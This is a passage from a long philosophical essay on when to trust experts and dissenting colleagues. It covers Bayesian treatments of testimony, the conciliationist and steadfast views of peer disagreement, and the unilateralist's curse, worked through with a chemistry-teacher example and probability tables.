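Mizrahi's critics attack different parts of his argument. Seidel (2014), in *From Reasonably Scrutinizing Authorities To Scepticism*, denies the premise about accuracy. He accepts that people should doubt authorities when they have reason to, but thinks accepting Mizrahi's conclusion would mean giving up justified trust as well. Hinton (2015), in *Mizrahi and Seidel*, thinks Mizrahi and Seidel are partly talking past each other, because they disagree about what counts as an "expert" and an "opinion".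 According to a later reply by Mizrahi, David Botting disputes the premise that an expert must be reliable for an argument from expert opinion to be strong.

Walton objects that Mizrahi has reduced the argument to "an expert says so, therefore it is so" and left out the premises that the six questions are meant to test. He takes the evidence of expert error seriously, including a 2010 book by Freedman that put the share of wrong findings in leading medical journals at about two thirds. But he concludes that people should question experts before relying on them. He and Mizrahi disagree less than they seem to, since Walton too would treat a warning as provisional until it has survived questioning.

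A more basic difficulty is the standard for experts. Mizrahi (2016), in *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are still Weak*, says that expert opinion should be significantly more likely to be true than novice opinion, and adds that it isn't even significantly more likely to be true than false. Neither comparison measures how strong the evidence is. When the good smoke alarm sounded on an ordinary day, a fire was still much less likely than not, but the alarm had multiplied the odds of one by 19. And if novices judge well, an expert who does no better still provides useful information.

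His thesis also gives the proponent little support. Suppose all five teachers are barely better than chance, each calling 55% of dangerous plans dangerous but also 45% of safe plans. If their errors are independent, the four warnings raise the probability of danger from 10% to about 20%. The proponent's own verdict of "safe" is as weak as each warning, and lowers the probability to about 17%.

Nor can the premise about accuracy hold for every question. A chemist who says that alcohol vapour burns is doing far better than chance.

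### When part of the argument is hearsay

Hahn and colleagues keep the source in the calculation even when the speaker gives reasons. Their approach extends earlier work by Hahn and Mike Oaksford, who used Bayes' theorem to explain why some arguments that logic textbooks call fallacies are reasonable. In their model, the listener doesn't observe the evidence. The listener hears a report of it from someone who may or may not be reliable:

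P(report | danger) = P(report | danger, reliable) × P(reliable) + P(report | danger, unreliable) × P(unreliable).

The same formula gives the probability of the report if the plan is safe. Dividing one probability by the other gives a likelihood ratio for the message and its source together.

Suppose a colleague says that she tested the demonstration and the flame flashed back. If she is reliable, she would report this for 90% of dangerous plans and 10% of safe ones, a ratio of 9. But the head thinks there is only a 60% chance that she is reliable. If she isn't, she would say it half the time, whether or not the plan is dangerous. The ratio then drops to 0.74 divided by 0.26, or about 2.8. Even if a reliable report would be conclusive, the ratio can't rise above 4 as long as the head has to take her word for it. A video of the test could remove most of that limit.

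This is compatible with screening off. In Yudkowsky's example, Arthur looks up the references and then no longer depends on Barry's or Charles's word. Hahn and colleagues describe listeners who can't do that. Most real objections can be checked only in part. The teacher can check whether a conclusion follows from a set of measurements, but he may have to trust that somebody made the measurements properly.

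Hahn and colleagues tested whether people combine message and source in this way. In one experiment, 97 sixth-form students in South Wales read short dialogues about four topics, including the safety of a new drug. One character called the drug safe because either one experiment or fifty had found no side effects. He had read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from an address at "wowee.com". The students rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the other character should be.

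Both factors mattered, but the source mattered more. The choice between *Science* and the email accounted for about 2.4 times as much of the variation in ratings as the choice between fifty experiments and one. Fifty experiments reported in *Science* were rated higher than the two separate effects would predict, as the model implies, but this extra effect was much smaller. The students couldn't inspect the experiments, so it made sense for them to care where the report came from.

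A further experiment measured changes in people's own beliefs. Each of 120 undergraduates received one of three messages about an energy drink, from either a consumer watchdog or a similar circular email. One message cited figures and scientific tests, another relied on praise from athletes, and the weakest mentioned the bubbles and the name. The source made a statistically significant difference only for the praise from athletes, which moved beliefs more when it came from the watchdog.

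The experiment shows that detailed figures can persuade people even when they come from a source that nobody should trust. It is less clear evidence of screening off, where good reasons make the source irrelevant, because the students had no way to check the tests cited in the email. Each group also had only 20 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. In two later experiments, reported in *The Appeal to Expert Opinion*, Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2015) found that people's ratings of appeals to experts broadly matched a Bayesian model. Such results describe how people weigh sources, but the case for weighing them that way still rests on the mathematics.

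### When the listener may have misjudged the argument

Screening off requires the listener to have the whole argument and be able to assess it, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that neither condition is ever fully met. A good authority is more likely to know of any evidence on the other side. If a student teacher and an accident investigator give the same argument that the demonstration is safe, the investigator's version deserves more trust, because she would probably have heard of any accidents that contradict it. Judging a step in the argument may also take intuitions that come only with decades of experience. Yudkowsky therefore gives slightly more credence to a statement about probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the same statement from himself.

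The requirement to assess the argument causes more trouble, because people can be wrong about whether they meet it. In his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, for example, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky's revised history of the ancient world and finding it convincing. He found the rebuttals convincing too, and then the replies to the rebuttals convinced him again. He eventually decided to believe the professors of archaeology. If false arguments in a field sound as good to him as true ones, an argument sounding good has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence that it is true.

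Alexander doesn't recommend this for everything. He still trusts his own reasoning on most matters, except when he meets a carefully built argument in a field he knows little about. The professors' agreement would also be worth nothing if nobody judged the evidence. But a proponent who finds every objection weak should consider whether he could recognise a good one.

Philosophers call evidence on that point higher-order evidence. It concerns how reliable a person's reasoning is, rather than the question they are reasoning about. Suppose the teacher checks his plan one evening, finds it safe, and then learns that the heater in his study has been leaking carbon monoxide. The leak has no bearing on whether alcohol vapour will reach a flame. He should still check the plan again in the morning, even if every step looks right to him that evening, because the carbon monoxide could have made him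 miss a mistake.

Able colleagues who have read the same argument and still object provide the same sort of evidence. In the example of the 1,000 plans, suppose the teacher has read the argument for danger and thinks it is weak. The table shows how the probability of danger changes with how often he misjudges arguments, in either direction. Each colleague responds to the argument's real strength as before, and their errors are independent of his and of one another's.

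| How often he misjudges an argument | His own reading only | One colleague objects | Four colleagues object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 1 time in 100 | 1.3% | 1.6% | 19% |
| 1 time in 5 | 3.8% | 10% | 47% |
| 1 time in 2 | 10% | 24% | 49% |

Screening off is complete only in the top row. If he misjudges one argument in five, as his colleagues do, four objections raise the probability from about 4% to 47%. They do this by making it 93% probable that the argument he thought weak is actually strong, not by adding new facts about alcohol. The figures never pass 50%, because even a strong argument would justify only 50% in this example. The four objections would raise the probability much less if the objectors had all made the same mistake.

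The confident person's intelligence becomes relevant again here, since a more intelligent reader might misjudge fewer arguments, though whether that happens is a question for experiments. But if he says his intelligence helps him judge arguments well, he also has to count the objectors' intelligence as a reason to think he misjudged this one.

Their objections are also a reason to look again. He can restate the argument until the colleague agrees that he has understood it, ask her which step he has got wrong, and measure the vapour. The more he does this, the less often he will misjudge such arguments and the closer he will get to the top row. Yudkowsky once found a small error in one of Jaynes's books. Jaynes had fifty more years of experience, but that didn't matter because anyone who knows algebra can check the working line by line.

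The spread of alcohol vapour is fairly well suited to that kind of checking, but whether a fourteen-year-old in the front row will lean over the dish to see better is not. A colleague who has taught that age group for thirty years may be unable to explain how she knows that one of them will, and the teacher would be unwise to ignore her for that reason.

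## Standing by one's own verdict against able objectors

Suppose the chemistry teacher has taken his colleagues' objections seriously and checked his plan again. He still finds it safe, and all four colleagues still call it dangerous. Conciliationists think he should move his opinion much closer to theirs, while steadfast philosophers think he may be entitled to keep his own.

### Who read the evidence correctly

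The philosopher Thomas Kelly gave an influential argument for keeping one's own verdict in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2006). He considers two equally intelligent, careful and well-informed people who study the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions. Nothing favoured either of them beforehand, but one may have assessed this evidence better, and Kelly thinks this can justify trusting that person's verdict over the other's. Two chess players of equal strength don't always draw. Likewise, the teacher need only claim to have judged this one plan better than the objectors did, and whether he is reasonable to stand firm depends on whether that claim is true.

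Kelly also argues that the number of people who object is partly an accident. If a tyrant killed everyone on one side of a debate, the arguments for that side would be as good as before. He also imagines a world where philosophers know all the arguments we know about a famous puzzle, but all happen to find the same side convincing. A student there has the same arguments as a student here, so Kelly doubts that she should reach a different conclusion. By this reasoning, the teacher should think the same of his plan as he would if his colleagues had never seen it.

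The tyrant's victims are a poor comparison, though, because killing them is not evidence about the arguments. The four colleagues read the plan, and their reaction is evidence about whether the teacher misread it.

Kelly later accepted much of this. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, he imagines a mathematician who proves a long-standing conjecture and shows the proof to four colleagues, one at a time. Each independently judges it unsound. The proof is in fact sound, but Kelly says she would be unreasonable to remain practically certain of it. He adds that even the first colleague's verdict must count for something. Otherwise she could go to each new colleague with her confidence unchanged, and even four rejections would not reduce it.

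His revised position, the Total Evidence View, is that both the original evidence and other people's reactions to it count. A genuine proof is such strong evidence that if one colleague fails to appreciate it, confidence in the conclusion should fall only to a limited extent. As more people judge independently, their opinions count for more and can eventually outweigh the original evidence almost completely.

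Kelly still rejects a rule that always splits the difference between peers. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% probability, and one person correctly settles on 20% while another settles on 80%. The rule moves both to 50%, regardless of the evidence. He finds the result even stranger when both people are wrong. If the evidence supports 30% but they believe 70% and 90%, both would move to 80%, and the rule seems to make that belief reasonable merely because they told each other their views.

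Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, replies that conciliation is the right response to one piece of evidence, the disagreement. It doesn't correct earlier mistakes, so the pair who meet at 80% are still unreasonable. The person who correctly began at 20% ends up at 50% because a peer's error misled her, and following misleading evidence is not a fault in her reasoning. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* likewise argues that someone who has read the evidence correctly should give a peer's view equal weight, though it is more tentative about people who have misread it.

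A more practical problem with Kelly's view is that the teacher doesn't know whether he is the one who read the evidence correctly. Kelly answers that a person who recognises what the evidence supports is usually better justified in thinking so than someone who only seems to recognise it. This is plausible for a short proof. But Christensen imagines taking part in trials of a drug that damages algebraic reasoning without the user noticing. In recordings of earlier sessions, he watches himself heatedly defending obvious mistakes. The next time he takes a pill, which may be the drug or a placebo, he should doubt his algebra even if he got the placebo and every step is right. Similarly, the teacher would feel equally sure if he had misread the evidence, so it doesn't help him to be told that he may stand firm if he has read it correctly.

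### Disagreeing with David Lewis

Peter van Inwagen put the problem more personally in a 1992 essay quoted in *Beware of Disagreeing with Lewis*. He believed that free will is incompatible with determinism, the view that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. He asked how he could go on believing this when David Lewis, whom he called "a philosopher of truly formidable intelligence and insight and ability", already knew the arguments for it and rejected it.

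Van Inwagen used the example to attack a double standard, though people often cite it in support of steadfastness. He thought critics demanded sufficient evidence for religious beliefs but not for their other beliefs. *Reasonable Disagreement* points out that he asserted, without argument, that some of his philosophical beliefs were justified. The defence it constructs for him is that if the arguments philosophers can state don't explain why they disagree, some of their reasons must be impossible to communicate, and he may have had such a reason.

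But Lewis may have had a private insight too, and neither man could inspect the other's. A proponent who claims such an insight also has to explain why his objectors lack it. As Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* notes, steadfast views that rely on special private evidence risk treating the other side as peers in appearance only. The insight may also belong to an objector, such as the colleague who has taught fourteen-year-olds for thirty years.

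### Christensen's rule against dismissing objectors for objecting

Christensen thinks the two camps differ mainly over whether a person may use their reasoning about the disputed question to judge the people who disagree with them. He holds that they may not, a rule he calls Independence. When the teacher decides how far to trust a colleague's verdict on the plan, he must therefore set aside the reasoning that led him to think the plan was safe.

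Suppose he ignores the rule and reasons that because the plan is safe, a colleague who calls it dangerous must be mistaken, so her objection gives him no reason for doubt. He has then set the odds of danger at 0 before considering her warning, and 0 multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still 0. The fourth objection leaves his odds unchanged, and so would a fortieth, even if it came from the fire service. A teacher whose plan really was dangerous could dismiss every objection in the same way. Christensen warns that a non-expert could use this tactic to dismiss large numbers of people whom he himself regards as experts.

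The rule still lets the teacher think less of a colleague when she objects, as he did in the earlier calculation about a possible alarmist. That calculation started from how often such demonstrations are dangerous, not from his reasons for thinking this one safe, so it didn't assume what he was trying to find out.

The rule alone also does not require anyone to change their mind. *From Independence to Conciliationism* quotes Christensen's explanation that conciliation also requires judging, without relying on the dispute, that the objector is equally likely to have read the evidence correctly. The teacher can still discount a colleague who only skimmed the plan.

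### Knowing that one is sober, attentive and sincere

Steadfast philosophers reply that the rule gives the wrong answer when someone has excellent reason to be sure. Christensen discusses a version of the restaurant case based on examples by Jennifer Lackey, Ernest Sosa and Bryan Frances. A diner works out the bill on paper, checks it, and repeats it several ways on a reliable calculator, getting $43 every time. His friend, who seems to have been just as careful, says the total is $45. Many people think he should stay almost as confident as before and suspect that something odd has happened to her. Sosa and Lackey conclude that he may discount her answer because of the disagreement itself.

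Lackey's explanation is that he has what she calls personal information. He knows that he was paying attention, feels clear-headed and isn't joking, and he can't be nearly as sure of these things about his friend.

A diner can rule out that he himself is joking, drunk or only pretending to calculate, but he can't be as sure about his friend. Some invented figures show why this matters after careful checking but hardly at all after a quick mental sum. Suppose each of them slips on 5% of mental sums, and there is a 0.1% chance that one of these is true of her. If they disagree after one mental sum each, the odds that the mistake is hers rather than his are about 5.1 to 5. If careful checking cuts each person's chance of a slip to 0.001%, the odds become about 0.101 to 0.001, or 101 to 1, because a joke is now much more likely than a slip.

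Christensen accepts Lackey's explanation but denies that it breaks his rule. The diner doesn't use the figure $43 in his reasoning, and he could have worked it all out before the bill arrived, knowing only how carefully he would check and what he could and couldn't know about his friend.

The teacher also has personal information, since he knows that he is sober, that he read the whole plan and that he means what he says. But he most likely disagrees with his colleagues because of an ordinary oversight, such as forgetting that somebody might refill the dish while it is hot, and a sober, attentive and sincere person can still overlook a danger. To dismiss their objection, he would also have to suppose that all four colleagues were joking or unwell, which is much less believable than one friend playing a trick. Christensen notes that beliefs as secure as the one about the carefully checked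 bill are almost never seriously disputed.

### Whether conciliation undermines itself

Another objection to conciliation is that it gives its own supporters a reason to doubt it. Many able philosophers reject conciliation, so its supporters should become less confident in it and, if enough able philosophers disagree, perhaps give it up. Steadfastness doesn't have this problem. Kelly admitted in 2006 that he found it unsettling that so many of his peers rejected his view, but he didn't count their disagreement as a good reason to doubt it.

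He also saw that this consistency proved little, because if the pressure of disagreement ever made him accept conciliation, he could then praise himself for responding to evidence.

Christensen applies his own view, conciliation, to himself, though not perfectly. He said in an interview with 3:16 AM that he is significantly less confident in it than he would be if all excellent epistemologists endorsed it. He also suspects that he is a bit more confident than the view allows.

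In *How to Disagree about How to Disagree* (2010), Elga answers the objection by recommending conciliation about everything except the right way to respond to disagreement. He compares conciliation without this exception to a consumer magazine that recommends one toaster but also tells its readers to trust a rival magazine, which recommends another. Nobody can follow all of that advice. To be consistent, a magazine that offers ratings has to rank its own advice first. Elga thinks the same is true of any fundamental rule for forming beliefs, so he denies that the exception is arbitrary.

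His answer removes the inconsistency but doesn't show that conciliation is true. A steadfast rule could make the same exception for itself, so we need other arguments to choose between the two. *More Hope for Conciliationism* argues that conciliation probably follows if evidence about the quality of our reasoning should affect our other beliefs at all, though it leaves open whether it should. Anyone who agrees that the teacher should recheck his plan after the carbon monoxide leak already accepts that such evidence should affect other beliefs in at least one case.

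In any case, the objection gives the teacher little help. His dispute is about burning alcohol, so Elga's exception doesn't cover it, and doubts about conciliation don't justify certainty that it is false. In the earlier calculation, the probability of danger was 88% if he counts his four colleagues and 3% if he relies on his own verdict. If he is 60% confident that he should count them, a rough compromise is 0.6 × 88% + 0.4 × 3%, or about 54%, which is still too high for him to light the burner on Friday.

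### When the experts have little reason to be right

In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky argues that people can sometimes know better than the experts, and can often tell when by looking at incentives. Badly mispriced shares are very hard to find, because anyone who noticed one could make money by correcting the price. But if the people who make a decision gain nothing by getting it right, and nobody else can profit by correcting them, a mistake can last for years even when many outsiders have noticed it.

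Yudkowsky's main example is the Bank of Japan. He believed that it was creating too little money and that this had cost Japan trillions of dollars in lost growth. A friend asked how he could think he knew better than the bank's professional economists. He answered that the bank's governors wouldn't get rich from a better policy, and that no outsider could take over the policy and profit from fixing it. He had also read economists who criticised the bank and judged that they had the better argument, so he was siding with some experts against others.

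In 2013, under a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, the bank did roughly what its critics wanted and began creating money on a huge scale. Yudkowsky reported that Japan's inflation-adjusted output promptly grew by 2.3% after trending downward, and he took this as confirmation.

Critics later disputed these facts. Japan's output had fallen sharply in the 2008–09 recession but had grown in most other years before 2013, so it had not been on a steady downward trend. It didn't grow clearly faster in the years after the change, and inflation stayed below the bank's 2% target for most of the following decade. The example is therefore poor evidence that Yudkowsky can tell when experts are wrong. It doesn't show that the old policy was right either, particularly since a rise in sales tax in 2014 makes the effect of the new one hard to isolate.

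Even if he had described the facts correctly, the incentives would have explained only why a mistake could go uncorrected. He needed the economic argument to show that the bank was making one, and that it was creating too little money rather than too much.

The teacher can make a similar case about his colleagues. They would share the blame for a burned pupil but get no credit for a memorable lesson, so they have a reason to object too often. This explanation satisfies Christensen's rule, because he could have given it before anyone read his plan. If fear of blame leads the four to object to 60% of safe plans instead of 20%, the probability of danger falls from 88% to 8%. But he has to find out whether they do object that often, for example by looking at which plans they have approved. He also has to consider his own incentives, since he designed the demonstration and would enjoy the applause.

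A person who wants to give his own verdict extra weight also needs a long record of being right in similar disagreements. Someone with an even chance of being right in each dispute would be right three times in a row one time in eight, but would be right in at least nine out of ten only about one time in ninety. The record has to include the disputes in which he was wrong, which people tend to forget when they compare themselves to lone innovators who were right.

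Someone or something other than the teacher must also decide who was right in each dispute. Kelly allows that a person who consistently reads the evidence better than a friend can reasonably come to see himself as the better judge, even without an outside check. But a person who consistently reads it worse would reach the same conclusion about himself with equal confidence. Measuring the vapour could settle some of the teacher's disputes, but a series of lessons without an accident would settle very little. If a demonstration burns a pupil once in every five hundred lessons, there is a 98% chance that ten lessons would pass without a burn.

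## Holding back even when the objectors seem wrong

Suppose the chemistry teacher still puts the probability of danger at 3%. Whether he should light the burner on Friday also depends on how good the lesson would be and how badly a pupil could be hurt. His colleagues may give him a reason to leave the burner off even if they barely change his mind about the danger.

### How improbable the danger must be

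Call the benefit of the lesson B if the demonstration is safe, and the loss he should expect L if it is dangerous. If the probability of danger is p, he should go ahead only if

(1 − p) × B > p × L, which is the same as p < B/(B + L).

The odds of danger must be lower than B to L. If the loss would be a hundred times as large as the benefit, the limit on the probability of danger is 1/101, or about 1%. If the loss would be twice as large, the limit is one third. The table compares these limits with the teacher's own 3% and with two results of the five-person calculation.

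| Loss compared with benefit | Highest acceptable probability | His verdict alone (3%) | Plus four colleagues who object to most plans (8%) | Plus four careful colleagues (88%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 33% | Go ahead | Go ahead | Hold back |
| 20 times | 4.8% | Go ahead | Hold back | Hold back |
| 100 times | 1% | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back |

In the middle row, four weak warnings change what he should do, even though he is still 92% sure that the plan is safe. In the bottom row, he should hold back even before anyone objects. If he was about to go ahead anyway, he had probably asked only whether the plan was safe, not whether it was safe enough to go ahead.

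B is only what he would lose by holding back. If he could measure the vapour over the weekend and light the burner a week later, B is the value of lighting it a week sooner, and the limit is much lower. If an idea benefits nobody, as Yudkowsky thought was true of Roko's post, B is zero and any probability of danger is too high.

People can also abuse the rule by exaggerating L. An objector who imagines a loss a million times the benefit lowers the limit to one in a million, and hardly anyone can show that a plan is that safe. Claims about the size of a loss therefore need evidence too. If holding back could hurt someone, as delaying a vaccine could, avoiding that harm counts as part of B.

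### The most optimistic person decides

Another argument for holding back applies when several people can each act alone. Suppose each of the five teachers has a copy of the plan and could send it to the magazine, and all of them want what is best for its readers. If four decide against sending it and one decides in favour, the magazine still gets the plan. When each person acts on their own judgment, the group does harmful things too often, even if everyone means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

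In their model, an initiative has a true value V, which is the same whoever undertakes it and is negative if the initiative is harmful. Each of N people estimates V with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and are as likely to be too high as too low. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, one person leaves a harmful initiative alone with probability F(−V), and all N people do so with probability F(−V)^N. The probability that somebody acts is therefore

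1 − F(−V)^N.

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single person acts wrongly only if their error is above 1, which has a probability of 16%. The probability that at least one person does so is about 50% with four people, 58% with five and 82% with ten. More harmful initiatives are less likely to be undertaken by mistake. If V is −2, the probability that at least one of five people acts is about 11%.

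N is the number of people who can act, not the number who object. If the proponent alone could send the plan, the probability of a mistake would be 16%, no matter how many colleagues had opinions about it.

The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse in auctions. If bidders' estimates of an object's worth are right on average, the highest bidder has probably overestimated it. A person who turns out to be the only one in favour of an initiative has probably overestimated its value in the same way. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner, released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia. Many others could have done the same and hadn't. Bostrom and colleagues quote his reported opinion that a few rabbits "could do little harm". The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

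### Talking, correcting and deferring

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which anyone who could act alone should become less likely to do so. The reduction should be large enough to cancel the group's bias if everyone made it. They describe three ways to follow the principle.

People can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, a post about campaigning on behalf of AI systems that might have minds, gives an example with ten organisations that each misjudge a harmful campaign 10% of the time. The probability that at least one launches it is 65%, and it would fall to 26% if internal and external criticism cut each organisation's error rate to 3%. But the people who could act may not know of one another, sharing the details may itself be dangerous, and they may still disagree afterwards.

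Someone who can't consult the others can still correct his own estimate. The teacher's decision matters only if everyone else has decided against sending the plan, since otherwise someone else will send it anyway. He should therefore estimate the plan's value on the assumption that they have all decided against it. Sensible bidders at an auction make the same correction when they bid less than they think an object is worth.

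Bostrom and colleagues calculate how large the correction should be when the true values of initiatives are spread around zero as widely as people's errors. One person acting alone should proceed if their estimate is above 0. With two people, each should proceed only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. For two people, the threshold is 0.54 because half of any estimate in this example is error on average, so an estimate of 0.54 suggests a true value of 0.27. If the other person's estimate was below 0.54, the expected true value falls by another 0.27, to zero.

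With four people, raising the estimated value each requires before acting from 0 to 1 cuts the probability that someone undertakes an initiative worth −1 from about 50% to 9%. An initiative worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time.

This correction substitutes for judgments the teacher hasn't heard. Once he has included his four colleagues' warnings in his calculation, he shouldn't lower his estimate again just because he is the most optimistic of the five, since that would count the same evidence twice.

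*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, examines what happens if everybody makes the correction. It uses game theory that Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer published in 1998. Suppose a paper is equally likely to be good or harmful, and each of five people forms an impression of it that is right 80% of the time. If everyone follows their impression, one person's decision matters only when the other four have a bad impression. With one good impression against four bad ones, the odds are 64 to 1 that the paper is harmful. The teacher multiplied his colleagues' warnings in the same way, but here the person infers the others' impressions without hearing from them.

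If all five reason like this, all of them stay silent whatever they think. But then their silence reveals nothing, and each has only their own impression to go on, which is a reason to publish again. The way out is for each person with a good impression to publish only some of the time. For fifteen people who are right 75% of the time, and who consider the two kinds of mistake equally bad, the right frequency is about 15%. The formulas in the post give these results for the group, along with those for a vote:

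| How fifteen people decide | A harmful paper comes out | A good paper stays unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own impression | 99% | Almost never |
| Each one in favour publishes 15% of the time | 43% | 18% |
| Majority vote | 2% | 2% |

So the curse has its full effect only on people who ignore what they can infer from their position. But even perfectly rational people do badly if they don't talk to one another.

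Bostrom and colleagues sum up the third remedy as "comply in action, defy in thought". The teacher may go on believing, and saying, that his plan is safe to publish, but he lets the group decide whether to send it. Almost any rule that takes the decision away from the most optimistic person will help. Even letting the tallest person decide would work, because tall people aren't especially optimistic. In the example with five people, that rule cuts the probability of a harmful act from 58% to 16%. A majority vote cuts it to 3%, because one person's large error can't settle the result.

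They prefer rules that people might accept, such as following existing laws and customs or holding a vote. If a vote is impossible, each person can imagine one and act only if they expect a majority would vote in favour. Biologists in the United States created a new procedure in 1974 by agreeing to pause experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for continuing.

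Deciding who should vote is harder. Counting only those able to act leaves out people who thought the idea was bad and so never learned how to carry it out. It also leaves out the people who would be hurt, such as the fourteen-year-olds in the front row, who have no copy of the plan.

The teacher may object that this rule is for people who are wrong and that he is right, but everyone who releases rabbits could say the same. A rule consequentialist, who thinks an act is right if it follows the rules that would work best if generally accepted, can answer that the rule binds the teacher even when he is right. Someone who judges each act by its own consequences has less reason to obey the rule and has to rely on the other two remedies. Bostrom and colleagues think such a person could still use the rule as a guide, because few people can work out the proper correction for themselves.

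### Whether people correct for being alone

Experiments suggest that most people correct too little. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026), a paper in economic theory, reanalyses bids that Charles Holt and Roger Sherman collected in 1994. A buyer made an offer to a seller who knew what the object was worth, so the seller's acceptance gave the buyer information about its value. In a version where ignoring this information leads to bids that are too high, the average bid was 3.78, while a fully rational buyer would have bid about 3. In a version where ignoring it leads to bids that are too low, the average was 0.74 instead of about 1. Where the information made no difference to the best bid, buyers offered 2.03 on average, almost exactly the right amount. Buyers could evidently do the arithmetic, but they didn't consider what acceptance would imply about the object's value.

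*It Only Takes One* (Joshua Lewis, Carter Allen and colleagues, 2024) tested the unilateralist's curse in eight experiments with 1,518 people. Some experiments were games for money, and others gave scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges. Participants often acted when their own information made acting look only slightly better than not acting, even though others might have known more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which sometimes stopped them from doing things that looked worthwhile. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted too often. When only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high, fear of responsibility made them more careful.

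In one of the games, a group opens box A unless at least one member insists on box B, and only one box contains a prize. Each member gets a private clue and knows how reliable it is. *Unilateralist*, a 2025 computer model by Baldava, fits simple curves to the results. In groups of three, people insist on B once their clue is about 76% reliable, close to the best threshold of 75%. In groups of fifty, their threshold is about 77%, when it should be 97%. Increasing the prize from one cent to a dollar raises the threshold by only about four points. The figures are rough and come from a model built for a course, but they fit the conclusion of Joshua Lewis and colleagues that people do tolerably well in small groups. A teacher with four colleagues may therefore need less correction than an author whose idea thousands of people could publish.

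### Lone actors who were right

Bostrom and colleagues raise the most obvious objection themselves. The world might be worse off if everyone in history had followed their principle, because much of what we now call progress began with people who defied their contemporaries. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Hardly any others with access to the documents would have voted to release them.

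They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures. They suggest that Ellsberg could have imagined a vote that included the public. Finally, they argue that other pressures, such as deference to the Church, may have made people in the past much too reluctant to act alone. The curse would then have pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. They suspect that these pressures have weakened in science, which now rewards originality.

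*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, argues that the pressure to conform has not gone away. People still conform by reflex and stay loyal to their friends, and dissenters still lose money and promotions. The post argues that a general principle of conformity would slow progress everywhere to prevent harm in a few areas, such as weapons technology, where people already understand the danger. It says that anyone who wants to stop an action should point to a specific harm.

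The post names several lone actors who did good, including Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who made his colleagues wash their hands before delivering babies. Tubman is a poor counterexample because the model applies only to people with the same aims, and slaveholders didn't share hers. Semmelweis is a better one, since his opponents also wanted their patients to live. But individual cases like these, or like Austin's rabbits, can't show how often lone actors are right.

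Many cases are also hard to classify. In the 2010s a research team built the horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA and published its methods. In *Horsepox synthesis* (2018), Gregory Lewis asked whether this was an example of the curse, in which one scientist in a hundred goes ahead with work the rest would leave alone. In *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus*, DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall were less alarmed. They judged that such work would remain technically difficult even after publication, which limits who could misuse it, and they considered its possible use for a smallpox vaccine. Unless someone misuses the methods or the vaccine succeeds, people may never agree on the answer.

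*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) is the most useful reply to the principle because it shows where the principle is needed. It accepts the mathematics but points out that institutions often deal with the problem already. If a researcher's software finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects, the researcher should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch them. Likewise, most new businesses fail, but society benefits when people start them.

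Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where no such protection exists, as with small risks of enormous harm, badly regulated industries and new technologies. His example of poor regulation is leaded petrol, whose designer should have been much more careful because governments in the 1920s couldn't control pollution effectively. By the same reasoning, even if his colleagues doubt the plan, the teacher can send it to a magazine that tests every demonstration. But if the magazine prints whatever it receives, he is the last person who can stop a mistake.

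### When any objector can stop everything

Giving every objector a veto creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic person then decides. The mathematics is the same with the sign reversed. In a Norse myth that Bostrom and colleagues retell, the dead god Baldr may return only if everything in the world weeps for him, and he stays dead because one giantess refuses.

William MacAskill calls this the "bureaucrat's curse" in *EA and the current funding situation* (2022). He helped found effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with donations and careers, and he thought it was generally too cautious. He had seen people ask for comments on a project, receive one strong objection, and then feel irresponsible going ahead even when it was the right thing to do. This was one insider's impression, and in the same post he welcomed the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried,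 whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in a fraud scandal a few months later.

*Digital minds advocacy* describes acting alone and requiring consensus as two ends of a range. A group can choose any point between them. Suppose that five people judge whether an idea is harmful, that their errors are independent, and that each is right 84% of the time, which is the rate for an initiative worth −1 or +1 in the model of Bostrom and colleagues.

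| Approvals needed from five people | A harmful idea goes ahead | A good idea is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (anyone can act) | 58% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 18% | 0.3% |
| 3 (majority) | 3% | 3% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 18% |
| 5 (anyone can veto) | 0.01% | 58% |

The best rule depends on the ratio of loss to benefit, just as it did for one person. If good and harmful ideas are equally common, a majority vote is best as long as the loss is less than about five times the benefit. Above that, the group should require four approvals. Giving everyone a veto is best only when the loss reaches about 150 times the benefit. A head teacher who lets any nervous colleague cancel a lesson therefore needs to believe that the possible injuries are very serious or that the lessons are worth very little.

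None of these rules would allow the teacher to go ahead with only his own approval, except the one that lets anyone act.

### Where the argument for holding back is weaker

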